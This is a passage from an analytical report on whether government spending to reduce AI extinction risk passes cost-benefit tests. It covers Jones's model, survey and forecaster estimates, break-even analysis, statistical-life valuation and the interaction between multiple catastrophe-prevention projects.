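The model's baseline answer, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, would cost 1.58 years of GDP. That is more than the 1.2 years of GDP that removing the entire 1% risk would be worth by Jones's own calculation, and the programme would remove a third of that risk.

The programme costs about $134,000 per American over the decade. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The benefit-cost ratio is roughly 0.25, so the supposedly optimal spending level would fail the cost-benefit test that the $400 billion package passed.

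Jones's equations mix years with ten-year periods. He measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period, so x = 1 means a decade's GDP and x = 0.1 means a year's. In those units, a life worth 120 years of consumption is worth 12 periods of it, but his equations use 120. Solving them with 120 reproduces the published results for periods of 5, 10 and 20 years, so the problem isn't just loose wording.

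Matching the years means dividing the value of life by T. The baseline product in the zero-spending rule then falls from 4.2 to 0.42, and because this is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero in every other row of Jones's first set of results except the one with a future generation, where it falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 2.7%. The first dollar spent on mitigation buys about 50 cents' worth of safety, averaged over the ranges in his main simulation.

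With the baseline inputs, even a modest programme costs the United States more than the benefit is worth. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. On his risk curve, that sum lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.0012 percentage points, but the United States would need a reduction of 0.003 points to break even.

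This does not overturn his conclusion, because his baseline risk is low compared with the survey he cites. With a ten-year period, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. So the 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5% is the answer for a risk of 5%, and his 15.8% is the answer for a risk of 10%. The two survey medians are 5% and 10%. If the initial risk can be anything up to 10%, the first dollar buys about $2.60 of safety on average.

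With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates can still defend spending trillions of dollars a year, but if the risk is 1%, spending is worthwhile only if mitigation works better than Jones assumes. Lashkari's reasons for caution about the survey include how its questions were framed and people's tendency to overstate small probabilities.

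Spending would also be justified at a 1% risk if mitigation were more effective. If each dollar did ten times as much as in the baseline, a tenth of a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and the best amount to spend would be about 2% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones has no evidence that settles whether ξ should be 0.5 or much higher or lower. For a risk between 0.24% and 2.4%, the value of ξ determines whether a government should spend hundreds of billions of dollars or nothing.

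The published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), makes the same main claims. Jones's abstract repeats the COVID-19 comparison, the $100,000 shortcut, and the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. The one notable difference is that the risks now arise over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Jones's January 2025 draft already included the baseline inputs and the 15.8% result.

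### Who would do the spending

Jones models a representative person, which leaves out governments and rival countries. Chevalier notes that Jones never says who would spend the money, and suggests reading the model as each national government acting for its own citizens. This fits the inputs, since the VSL, consumption and GDP are all American. But it means treating the United States as if it were alone. If Britain or China also paid for safety research, their spending would eliminate some of the removable risk and change the best amount for the United States to spend, so each country would have a reason to wait for the others.

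Chevalier tests the model's logic against asteroid defence, which also protects everyone. By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024. She then assumes a deliberately generous cost of $3 billion and guesses that the work has halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that lowers the probability of disaster by 0.0012 percentage points, which prevents about 4,100 expected American deaths. That is roughly $0.75 million per death prevented, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

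The estimate is rough, as Chevalier says. It treats an asteroid that hits one part of the country as if it would kill every American, which makes the implied value of a life too low. It also leaves out protection after the first ten years, which makes the value too high. Still, the government seems to have spent far less on a real extinction risk than a VSL would justify. She suggests that people may not grasp very small probabilities, or may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Low spending on asteroids can't show which explanation is right, or whether the amount was sensible.

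### A planner for all of humanity

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also concludes that its decision-maker "would be willing to pay high amounts to prevent extinction risk", but this decision-maker is a benevolent planner who acts for all humankind. The planner can either let AI take over the economy's main decisions, which might bring enormous growth or kill everyone, or refuse and keep growth at 1.75% a year.

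Refusing has a cost, because the planner gives up the extra growth. With growth of 30% a year after a successful takeover and a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Largest extinction risk the planner accepts |
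|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, where even limitless wealth adds only finite utility. They give the middle figure as 0.0028% in the text, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. They add that the planner's willingness to pay remains "remarkable" even when risk aversion is low enough for the planner to gamble on growth.

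This planner acts for the whole world, but a national planner would be just as cautious about the gamble if its citizens had the same consumption, growth and risk, because the calculation uses consumption per person and leaves out the number of people.

The caution comes from the value of life, which Growiec and Prettner derive from their utility function and the ratio of today's consumption to the level at which life in the model is worth nothing, rather than from a VSL. Their results imply a ratio of about 47,000. With risk aversion of 1.5, that makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. The closest match in the table is risk aversion of 1, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption and the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction. A government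 that values lives at $10 million therefore can't cite the 0.28% limit to support its policy, because the limit depends on valuing life about a hundred times more highly.

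## How much risk reduction the money buys

The $400 billion package and Jones's model both rest on a guess about how far spending would lower the probability of catastrophe. That guess combines two quantities:

> risk reduction = probability of catastrophe without the policy × share of that probability the policy removes

A policy that removes a tenth of a 1% risk achieves the same reduction, 0.1 percentage points, as one that eliminates a 0.1% risk. It is easy to confuse the size of a risk with the reduction a policy would achieve, as Posner did, because evidence that a danger is large feels like evidence that money would reduce it.

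### How likely people think extinction is

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on nuclear, biological and AI risks. The organisers later became the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives the median forecasts of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

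| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' figure for 2050 is 37 times the superforecasters', and individuals disagreed far more. Excluding seven people, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecasts for this century were about 0.00009% and 37%, according to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

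For its newest figures, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates include extinction, so an expert's probability of extinction alone can't be higher, but it could be much lower.

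AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published much higher estimates in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the group collected the answers in December 2024 from people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. About 10% of those invited replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

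That 10% needs adjusting before it goes into the benefit formula, because the question as reported has no deadline and, like Ord's figure, covers futures in which people permanently lose control but stay alive. Someone who thinks such futures make up half of the 10% would use 5%.

The survey's sample may also be unrepresentative. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics refused too, the survey's risk estimates are too high. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at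 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts it at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree.

Few of the high estimates specify a time period. One that does comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

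The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low estimates seriously, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. The 2026 panel thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, so forecasters who underestimated progress may also have underestimated the danger.

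### What the forecasts do to the verdict

The package's $10 billion for AI is the easiest sum to justify. The table assumes that the government spends all of it today and that extinction would come at the end of the forecast period. It keeps the package's population of 330 million and $7 million VSL, but sets the death fraction to 1. It also treats the 2022 forecasts as the risk that remains from now on.

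| Forecast of AI extinction | Probability | Break-even risk reduction at 7% (percentage points) | Share of the risk to remove at 7% | Share at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0006 | 570% | 490% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.0022 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.0022 | 0.2% | 0.08% |

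In the first row, the whole risk is smaller than the break-even reduction, so even a programme that made AI perfectly safe until 2030 would fail the test. At a 7% discount rate, eliminating a 0.0001% risk is worth about $1.8 billion to Americans. Using the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million and a 3% rate raises that to about $4.2 billion, still less than half the cost.

The same superforecasters think the risk by 2050 is 300 times larger, so the $10 billion would only have to remove about a fourteenth of it to be worth spending. For someone with their views, the case for spending therefore depends mostly on how long the benefits last. Making only this decade's systems safer wouldn't justify the cost, but research that still protects people in the 2040s easily could.

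*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reaches a similar figure by starting from the value of a given reduction in risk. With a statistical life valued at $7 million and a 3% discount rate, a 1% relative reduction in the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2050 is worth $3.4 billion to the United States. A $10 billion programme would therefore have to cut that risk by about 3% to be worth its cost. For risk by 2030, the same 1% relative reduction is worth only about $20 million.

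The differences between forecasters matter more for larger sums. The table shows what share of the risk by 2050 each sum would have to remove, at the 7% rate. The 10% row is for readers whose views are closer to Hinton's.

| Probability of extinction by 2050 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 7% | 73% | impossible |
| 1.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

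A government unsure which row is right can average the probabilities, weighting each by how far it trusts the forecast, because the benefit is proportional to the probability. If it gives the superforecasters nine times as much weight as the AI experts, its probability by 2050 is 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 1.1%, or about 0.14%. Four-fifths of that comes from the AI experts' forecast, despite its low weight. A $100 billion programme would then have to remove about 16% of the risk, instead of the 73% required using the superforecasters' forecast alone. Even a small chance that the AI experts are right can therefore justify a good deal of spending, as long as the spending would work in the world they describe.

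### Whether the money would remove any of it

Counting only a country's own deaths might not justify costly measures, because a large risk is not always one that spending can reduce much. Someone could think extinction is very likely because the technical problem is nearly hopeless, in which case safety research would remove only a tiny share of the risk. Someone else could think extinction is unlikely because the problem is fairly easy, and expect a modest budget to solve most of what remains. Multiplying the pessimist's probability of extinction by the optimist's success rate gives a benefit that neither of them believes in.

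Estimating the share of risk a policy removes directly requires forecasts with and without the policy, and usually only one exists. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of a much smaller disaster within five years at 10% if nobody adds further safeguards. Without a matching figure for a world with those safeguards, we can't tell how much they would reduce the risk.

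The FRI panel made paired forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, but not for more and less safety spending. Its members also disagreed about what would happen without new policies. Some expected early disasters to force governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. If those members are right, early spending achieves less than it seems to, because governments would provide some of the protection anyway.

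Estimates of risk reduction per dollar are mostly assumptions. Jones's is one example. Another is Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points for a package of measures mostly against biological threats, which they defend with imagined worlds. A commenter on *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* recalled another forum user's guess that $100 million could reduce existential risk by about 0.01%, and said that other users' guesses varied widely. The commenter had never seen even a rough calculation of this kind for an actual grant.

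The ratios below put these guesses on one scale and show how far apart they are. The ratios assume imminent extinction, 340 million Americans and a $10 million VSL, so spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.00003 percentage points. The forum guess has two rows because 0.01% could mean 0.01 percentage points or 0.01% of the existing risk.

| Guess | Risk reduction per $1 billion (percentage points) | Benefit-cost ratio |
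|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, with a 1% initial risk | 0.000012 | 0.4 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points for $400 billion | 0.00025 | 8.5 |
| Forum guess, as a share of a 1% risk | 0.001 | 34 |
| Forum guess, in percentage points | 0.1 | 3,400 |

The highest guess is more than 8,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap reflects different amounts of spending. Jones considers hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the forum user considers a single $100 million, which would go to the best projects first. Scaling that user's guess up to $1 billion therefore probably overstates the risk reduction. Still, the gap is far larger than any that could come from choosing different official VSLs or discount rates. Even a small programme fails under Jones's baseline, but all the other rows pass comfortably.

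### The average dollar and the last dollar

Even a reliable estimate for the whole package wouldn't show how much to spend. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, made this objection when their chapter was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each extra dollar has to pass the test, even within a single part of the package. In the chapter's main calculation, the average dollar only just passes. If some dollars reduce risk much more than average, others must reduce it less, and a government following the test would stop before spending the full $400 billion.

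As an invented example for the AI part, suppose the first $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and each further billion does half as much as the one before. All $10 billion together then lower it by about 0.002 points. With the package's cautious inputs and a death fraction of 1, the programme needs a reduction of about 0.00085 points to break even, so it passes with about 2.3 times the reduction it needs.

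The $10 billion programme as a whole is worth its cost, but each billion is worth spending only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.000085 points. The fourth billion lowers it by 0.000125 points, and the fifth by only 0.000063. The right budget is therefore $4 billion, which buys 94% of the programme's risk reduction. The other $6 billion would be mostly wasted.

Ord also objected that the chapter's package passes a cost-benefit analysis only with "some educated guesswork." He argued that officials who do these analyses usually dislike basing large funding decisions on speculative estimates, so even a package that narrowly passed would not be a high priority. He guessed that an American package would have to be "notably more modest" to get funded on cost-benefit grounds.

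Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis should deal with the difference between average and marginal returns. In defence, he argued that the main calculation uses very cautious inputs, and that each proposed measure could plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. He then added the paragraph with the less cautious estimate of 0.5 points, but no new evidence about the measures.

The reply works better for whole measures than for the last dollar spent on each. In the invented example, switching to the $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even figure for each billion to about 0.000035 points. The fifth billion is now worth spending, but the sixth, at 0.000031 points, still isn't. When returns fall that steeply, making every dollar two and a half times as valuable adds only $1 billion to the right budget. It could add far more if returns fall slowly, so Ord's objection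 is strongest when the best projects are few and cheap.

Thornley answered the objection that the inputs are speculative by arguing that a speculative estimate can still be unbiased, and so as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair response to anyone who treats an uncertain benefit as zero, but it doesn't show that these estimates are unbiased. People tend to think well of programmes they propose, and a programme chosen because its estimated benefit looks unusually large is more likely than most to have an estimate that is too high.

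### How agencies manage without a probability

When US agencies have to justify a rule whose benefits they can't estimate, they usually use break-even analysis. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells analysts to work out how large the unquantified benefits would have to be for a rule to cover its costs. The 2023 draft specifically suggested calculating how much a rule would have to lower the probability of a catastrophic event to break even. The 2003 text, now back in force, allows the same calculation.

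Break-even analysis is well suited to terrorism, because an agency may know roughly what an attack would cost without knowing how often to expect one. When the Coast Guard issued a rule in 2016 on electronic readers for port workers' identity cards, its analysts calculated how often the readers would have to prevent an attack for the benefits to cover the cost. To use made-up numbers, if each attack would do $5 billion of damage, a rule that costs $50 million a year breaks even by preventing one attack every 100 years. Officials then decide whether the rule could plausibly prevent that many.

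At the 7% discount rate, the $10 billion AI programme must have at least about a 1 in 46,000 chance of preventing extinction by 2050 to justify its cost. An agency could publish this threshold without endorsing anyone's forecast, which would help if it later had to defend the analysis in public comments, White House review or court.

Somebody still has to judge whether the programme would reduce the risk by that much. Officials judging a port security rule can look at past attacks, foiled plots and intelligence reports, but nothing comparable exists for human extinction. Break-even analysis is therefore most useful when the required reduction is very large or very small. If it exceeds the whole risk, as it does for the superforecasters' 2030 forecast, the programme can't justify its cost however well it works. If $10 billion has to remove only a five-hundredth of the risk, a reader may not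 need much evidence that it would. A required reduction of 73% would need far more support than imagined worlds can provide.

### Harms nobody has listed

All of these calculations treat the catastrophe as a known event with an unknown probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for AI, the list of possible events is incomplete. A drug regulator knows what liver damage is and only has to find out how often a new drug causes it, but nobody has a complete list of what advanced AI could do. Analysts who rely on history also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

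Their remedy is to have one team write a detailed story about a catastrophe and a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The first team then publishes the results and writes another story, and the process repeats.

Part of this already happens for terrorism. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over the city. The insurers don't estimate how likely such an attack is.

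Leaving out a type of disaster biases the total downwards. If it happens at a rate λ per year, causes an average loss ξ, and an analyst who doesn't do this exercise would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the average error in that analyst's estimate is:

> error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose a disaster that would kill 1 million Americans has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. At $10 million per statistical life, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If an analyst had a 30% chance of thinking of this disaster, the analyst's estimate of losses would be too low by $700 million a year on average.

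The exercise could also push estimates too high, because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, so that they can call a frightening story nearly impossible. That protection fails if the underwriters are just as anxious as the writers. The underwriters also can't check their estimates against events that haven't happened, so the estimates would remain uncertain even if they were right on average.

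The detailed stories may be more useful for estimating effectiveness than for estimating probability. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads the poison through twenty New York subway cars. A measure could stop the attack at any of these steps, such as monitoring what people ask the system or watching laboratory supplies. If underwriters thought the attack had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and that monitoring would stop 40% of attempts, monitoring would reduce the risk by 0.04 percentage points a year. Those numbers are invented, but experts could argue about each one separately, which they can't do with a single figure of 0.1 points for a whole package of measures.

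Unlisted harms raise the total probability of catastrophe, but they strengthen the case for some kinds of spending more than others. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing about a danger nobody has thought of. Research that lets developers understand or shut down a misbehaving system might help with both listed and unlisted harms.

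## Whether the value of a statistical life applies when everyone is at risk

Every benefit so far comes from multiplying a VSL by a number of expected deaths. Economists estimate the VSL from the wages of workers, whose deaths on the job mostly happen one at a time. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, and multiplying the VSL by the country's whole population gives a sum that nobody could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the combined VSL of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of everything the United States will produce over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when a disaster threatens large numbers of people.

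The $400 billion package would lower the average American's chance of dying by 0.055 percentage points. A VSL could be accurate for a reduction that small even if it is badly wrong for valuing the whole population's lives at once.

### What people can afford

The average American consumed about $41,000 in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over 40 years. Estimates of the value of a statistical life average about seven times lifetime consumption, or $11.2 million. Someone who kept paying at that rate would run out of money after removing a one-in-seven chance of death.

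People would cut back well before then, because giving up a dollar hurts more when they have fewer left. How much more depends on their risk aversion, η. Martin and Pindyck derive a formula for the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as a disaster killing a share p of the population. The same formula gives the largest share of lifetime consumption that a person would pay to remove a probability p of dying:

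> share = 1 − (1 + (η − 1) × s × p)^(−1 ÷ (η − 1))

Here s, the VSL divided by lifetime consumption, is 7. With a risk aversion of 2, the share simplifies to 7p ÷ (1 + 7p). The table compares this payment with the usual multiplication.

| Chance of death removed | VSL × chance | What the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,120 | $1,119 |
| 1% | $112,000 | $105,000 |
| 10% | $1.12 million | $659,000 |
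| 50% | $5.6 million | $1.24 million |
| 100% | $11.2 million | $1.4 million |

The multiplication is almost exactly right for a risk of 1 in 10,000, a typical size in VSL studies. It is 7% too high for removing a 1% risk, 70% too high for removing a 10% risk, and eight times too high for certain death. A risk aversion of 4 would lower the payment for removing a 10% risk to about $500,000.

Even these payments are too high for a programme that must be funded soon. They are shares of what people will consume over 40 years, and a country can't spend all of its residents' future earnings this decade. This limit matters little for the package, which costs about $1,200 per American, but it matters a great deal if someone multiplies a 10% risk of extinction by $10 million per life and 340 million people, and concludes that Americans would pay $340 trillion to eliminate the risk.

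### When the risk is already high

Martin and Pindyck also expect people to pay "much more than the VSL" to avoid certain death or a high chance of it. As a total payment, this is impossible for the average American, who could never raise $11.2 million. It makes more sense as a claim about the price of a small cut in a large risk. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for savings, and will give up more of them for one extra percentage point of survival than someone who is almost sure to live. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect, and it follows from the definition of the VSL:

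> VSL = (u − v) ÷ ((1 − p) × u′ + p × v′)

Here u is the utility of a person's wealth if they live, and v is its utility if they die. u′ and v′ are the utility of one more dollar in each case, and p is the chance of death before the policy. Money left by the dead is normally useful to their heirs, so v′ is above zero. Extinction leaves no heirs, so v′ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary VSL divided by 1 − p. The VSL is then 1% higher than usual if p is 1%, 11% higher if p is 10%, and twice as high if p is 50%.

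So limits on what people can afford lower the value of a large cut in risk, and a high starting risk raises the value of a small one. Neither changes the value of the $400 billion package much. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in a catastrophe at about 1% before the package. Under the same assumptions, the 0.055-point cut in that risk is worth less than 1% more than simple multiplication gives. The correction is much larger for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 50%, and its direction depends on how much the policy cuts the risk. The ordinary VSL gives half the right value for a policy that cuts the risk slightly, and 4.5 times the right value for one that eliminates it.

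### Whether it is worse for people to die together

Suppose 1,000 people each have a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, so that on average one of them dies. Now suppose instead that they share a single 1-in-1,000 chance of all dying together. The expected number of deaths is still one, so adding up VSLs gives the same $10 million for removing either danger. Many people would guess that the public wants to pay more to prevent the shared disaster, a preference economists call catastrophe aversion.

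However, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people judge catastrophic risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. They also explain that catastrophe aversion can conflict with concern for equity. In the example, any deaths from the separate risks would almost certainly affect only one or a few families, while the shared risk gives everyone the same fate. A person who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer the shared risk, even though it could kill everybody.

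This evidence gives an analyst no good reason to use a higher VSL when many people would die at once. Attitudes to smaller disasters might still not carry over to extinction, which would leave nobody to mourn or rebuild. But someone who thinks extinction is worse for that reason is adding a separate value for humanity's survival rather than raising the value placed on each death.

### Good projects that are not worth doing together

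Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when prevention projects are large, funding every one whose benefit exceeds its cost can be the wrong policy for a government that faces several possible catastrophes.

In their example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date. Risk aversion is 2, so welfare at each date equals −1 divided by consumption.

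Facing both disasters, the country would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either one. Each project costs 35%, so each is worth doing on its own. But the country would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

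Preventing exactly one catastrophe is best, although preventing both is better than preventing neither. Suppose a country would give up 40% of its consumption for the first project and 60% for both. After giving up 40%, it has 60% left. Giving up another 20 percentage points would take a third of that, so the second project is worth 33% of the remaining consumption but costs 35%.

Picking the best project first and then looking for the next best can also go wrong. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), an earlier version of the article, gives an example with three disasters. Preventing the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A country that could prevent only one should choose the first. But the best plan is to prevent only the other two, because preventing both costs 36% and is worth about 55%.

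The same problem arises with small projects if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many possible disasters, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. A country with a risk aversion of 2 should prevent only 17 of them, and a country with a risk aversion of 4 should prevent only six.

Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe, though not AI. For each danger, the benefit of preventing it exceeds the cost of preventing it. With a risk aversion of 2, the best plan still leaves out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it includes the climate catastrophe and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck regard many of these inputs as speculative, so the example is stronger evidence that choosing between dangers is difficult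 than it is for ignoring any of them.

The ordinary rule is safe for the $400 billion package. Martin and Pindyck say that it works when projects are few and very small relative to the economy, and the package costs about 0.13% of GDP a year. Their formula gives the benefit-cost ratio that a second project must reach once the first is funded. At a risk aversion of 2, that ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − w), where w is the first project's value as a share of consumption. The package's benefit is about 0.2% of GDP a year for ten years, so other projects would need a ratio of at most 1.002 instead of 1. A permanent programme worth 15.8% of consumption, the share that Jones originally recommended spending on AI risk, would raise the required ratio to about 1.19. A government that spent on that scale could no longer judge its AI, pandemic and climate policies separately.

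Other dangers can also make prevention more valuable. In the 2015 example, the country would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent one disaster if that were the only threat, but 40% if it also faced the second. The second disaster makes people poorer, and a further fall in consumption hurts poorer people more.

In this model, partial protection is worth more than a proportional calculation would suggest. If eliminating a danger is worth 40% of consumption, halving its probability is worth 25% rather than 20%. This favours AI policies that can remove only part of the risk, as is true of most of them.

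### Extending the result to disasters that kill

Those examples involve lost income rather than lost lives. To compare the two, Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to work out how large a fall in a living person's consumption would be as bad as death. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, the equivalent fall is 88% if risk aversion is 2 and 58% if it is 4. It is smaller in the second case because higher risk aversion makes a given fall in consumption worse, while the VSL fixes how bad death is.

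They then apply this to pandemics. In their milder case, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. Society would permanently give up around 10% of its consumption to eliminate this danger. About two-fifths of that comes from the separate threat of severe recessions, which would leave people poorer when a pandemic struck.

Martin and Pindyck accept that summed VSLs are too high, so they check whether their conclusion holds with a lower VSL. Cutting the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to three roughly halves the amount society would pay. With a VSL of two or three times lifetime consumption, Americans would still have given up between $0.5 trillion and $1.3 trillion a year in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

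*Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an earlier draft (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), points out that people may pay more to prevent deadly disasters than purely economic ones, so projects to prevent deadly ones interfere with each other more. For example, preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

AI safety may not crowd out other projects in the same way. The pandemics in the model can recur, and they leave most people alive with their consumption unchanged, whereas extinction happens only once. Lowering the risk that nuclear war kills everyone would make AI safety slightly more valuable, because the people it saves would be less likely to die in a war. But people would pay for both programmes out of the same incomes, so spending on one would reduce what they were willing to pay for the other.

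### How far the US verdict moves

Since the VSL is a reasonable guide to small cuts in risk, the remaining question is which VSL to use. The table recalculates the package's benefit using four VSLs and three discount rates. It keeps Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 181,500 expected American deaths prevented and their ten-year delay. Brackets show the ratio of benefit to the $400 billion cost.

| VSL | 2% discount rate | 3% | 7% |
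|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $744 billion (1.9) | $675 billion (1.7) | $461 billion (1.2) |
| $7 million | $1.04 trillion (2.6) | $945 billion (2.4) | $646 billion (1.6) |
| $10 million | $1.49 trillion (3.7) | $1.35 trillion (3.4) | $923 billion (2.3) |
| $13 million | $1.94 trillion (4.8) | $1.76 trillion (4.4) | $1.20 trillion (3.0) |

The package passes in every cell of the table. It would fail only if the VSL were below $4.3 million at a 7% discount rate, $3.0 million at 3%, or $2.7 million at 2%. The highest benefit is about four times the lowest, while guesses about risk reduction vary far more.

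Agencies now use values of $12 million to $14 million, but there are good reasons to test much lower ones. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) warns that studies using older data on workplace deaths may overstate the VSL by 70% to 80%, partly because journals are more likely to publish some results than others. He wants agencies to rely on newer studies that use a full census of fatal injuries at work. If a $13 million estimate were 80% too high, the true figure would be about $7.2 million, and the package would still pass.

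The discount rate is also in dispute. Viscusi advised the White House to show results at both 2% and 3%, because the low interest rates behind the 2% figure might reflect temporary Federal Reserve policy. Over ten years, the choice between them changes the benefit by only about 10%. Using 7% makes a much larger difference, especially if the protection comes later than Shulman and Thornley assume. With a $7 million VSL, the package passes at 7% only if the prevented deaths would have occurred within about 17 years. The limit is 39 years at 3% and 58 years at 2%. Research funded today that prevents a catastrophe in the 2050s could therefore pass at 3% and fail at 7%.

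The case for spending $10 billion on AI has a wider margin for error than the case for the whole package. To be worth the cost, the AI spending would need to lower the risk by about 0.002 percentage points with the least favourable inputs in the table, and by about 0.0005 percentage points with the most favourable.

### Counting years of life

Health economists often count years of life instead of deaths. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. Analysts set a maximum price per QALY gained and recommend treatments that cost less than that.

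Shulman and Thornley apply this test to the package in a footnote. A catastrophe that killed every American would eliminate about 14.6 billion years of life, or roughly 44 years per person. Multiplying by the death fraction of 5/9 and the 0.1-percentage-point risk reduction gives an expected 8.1 million years saved. At $100,000 per QALY and a 7% discount rate, those years are worth $412 billion, just above the $400 billion cost.

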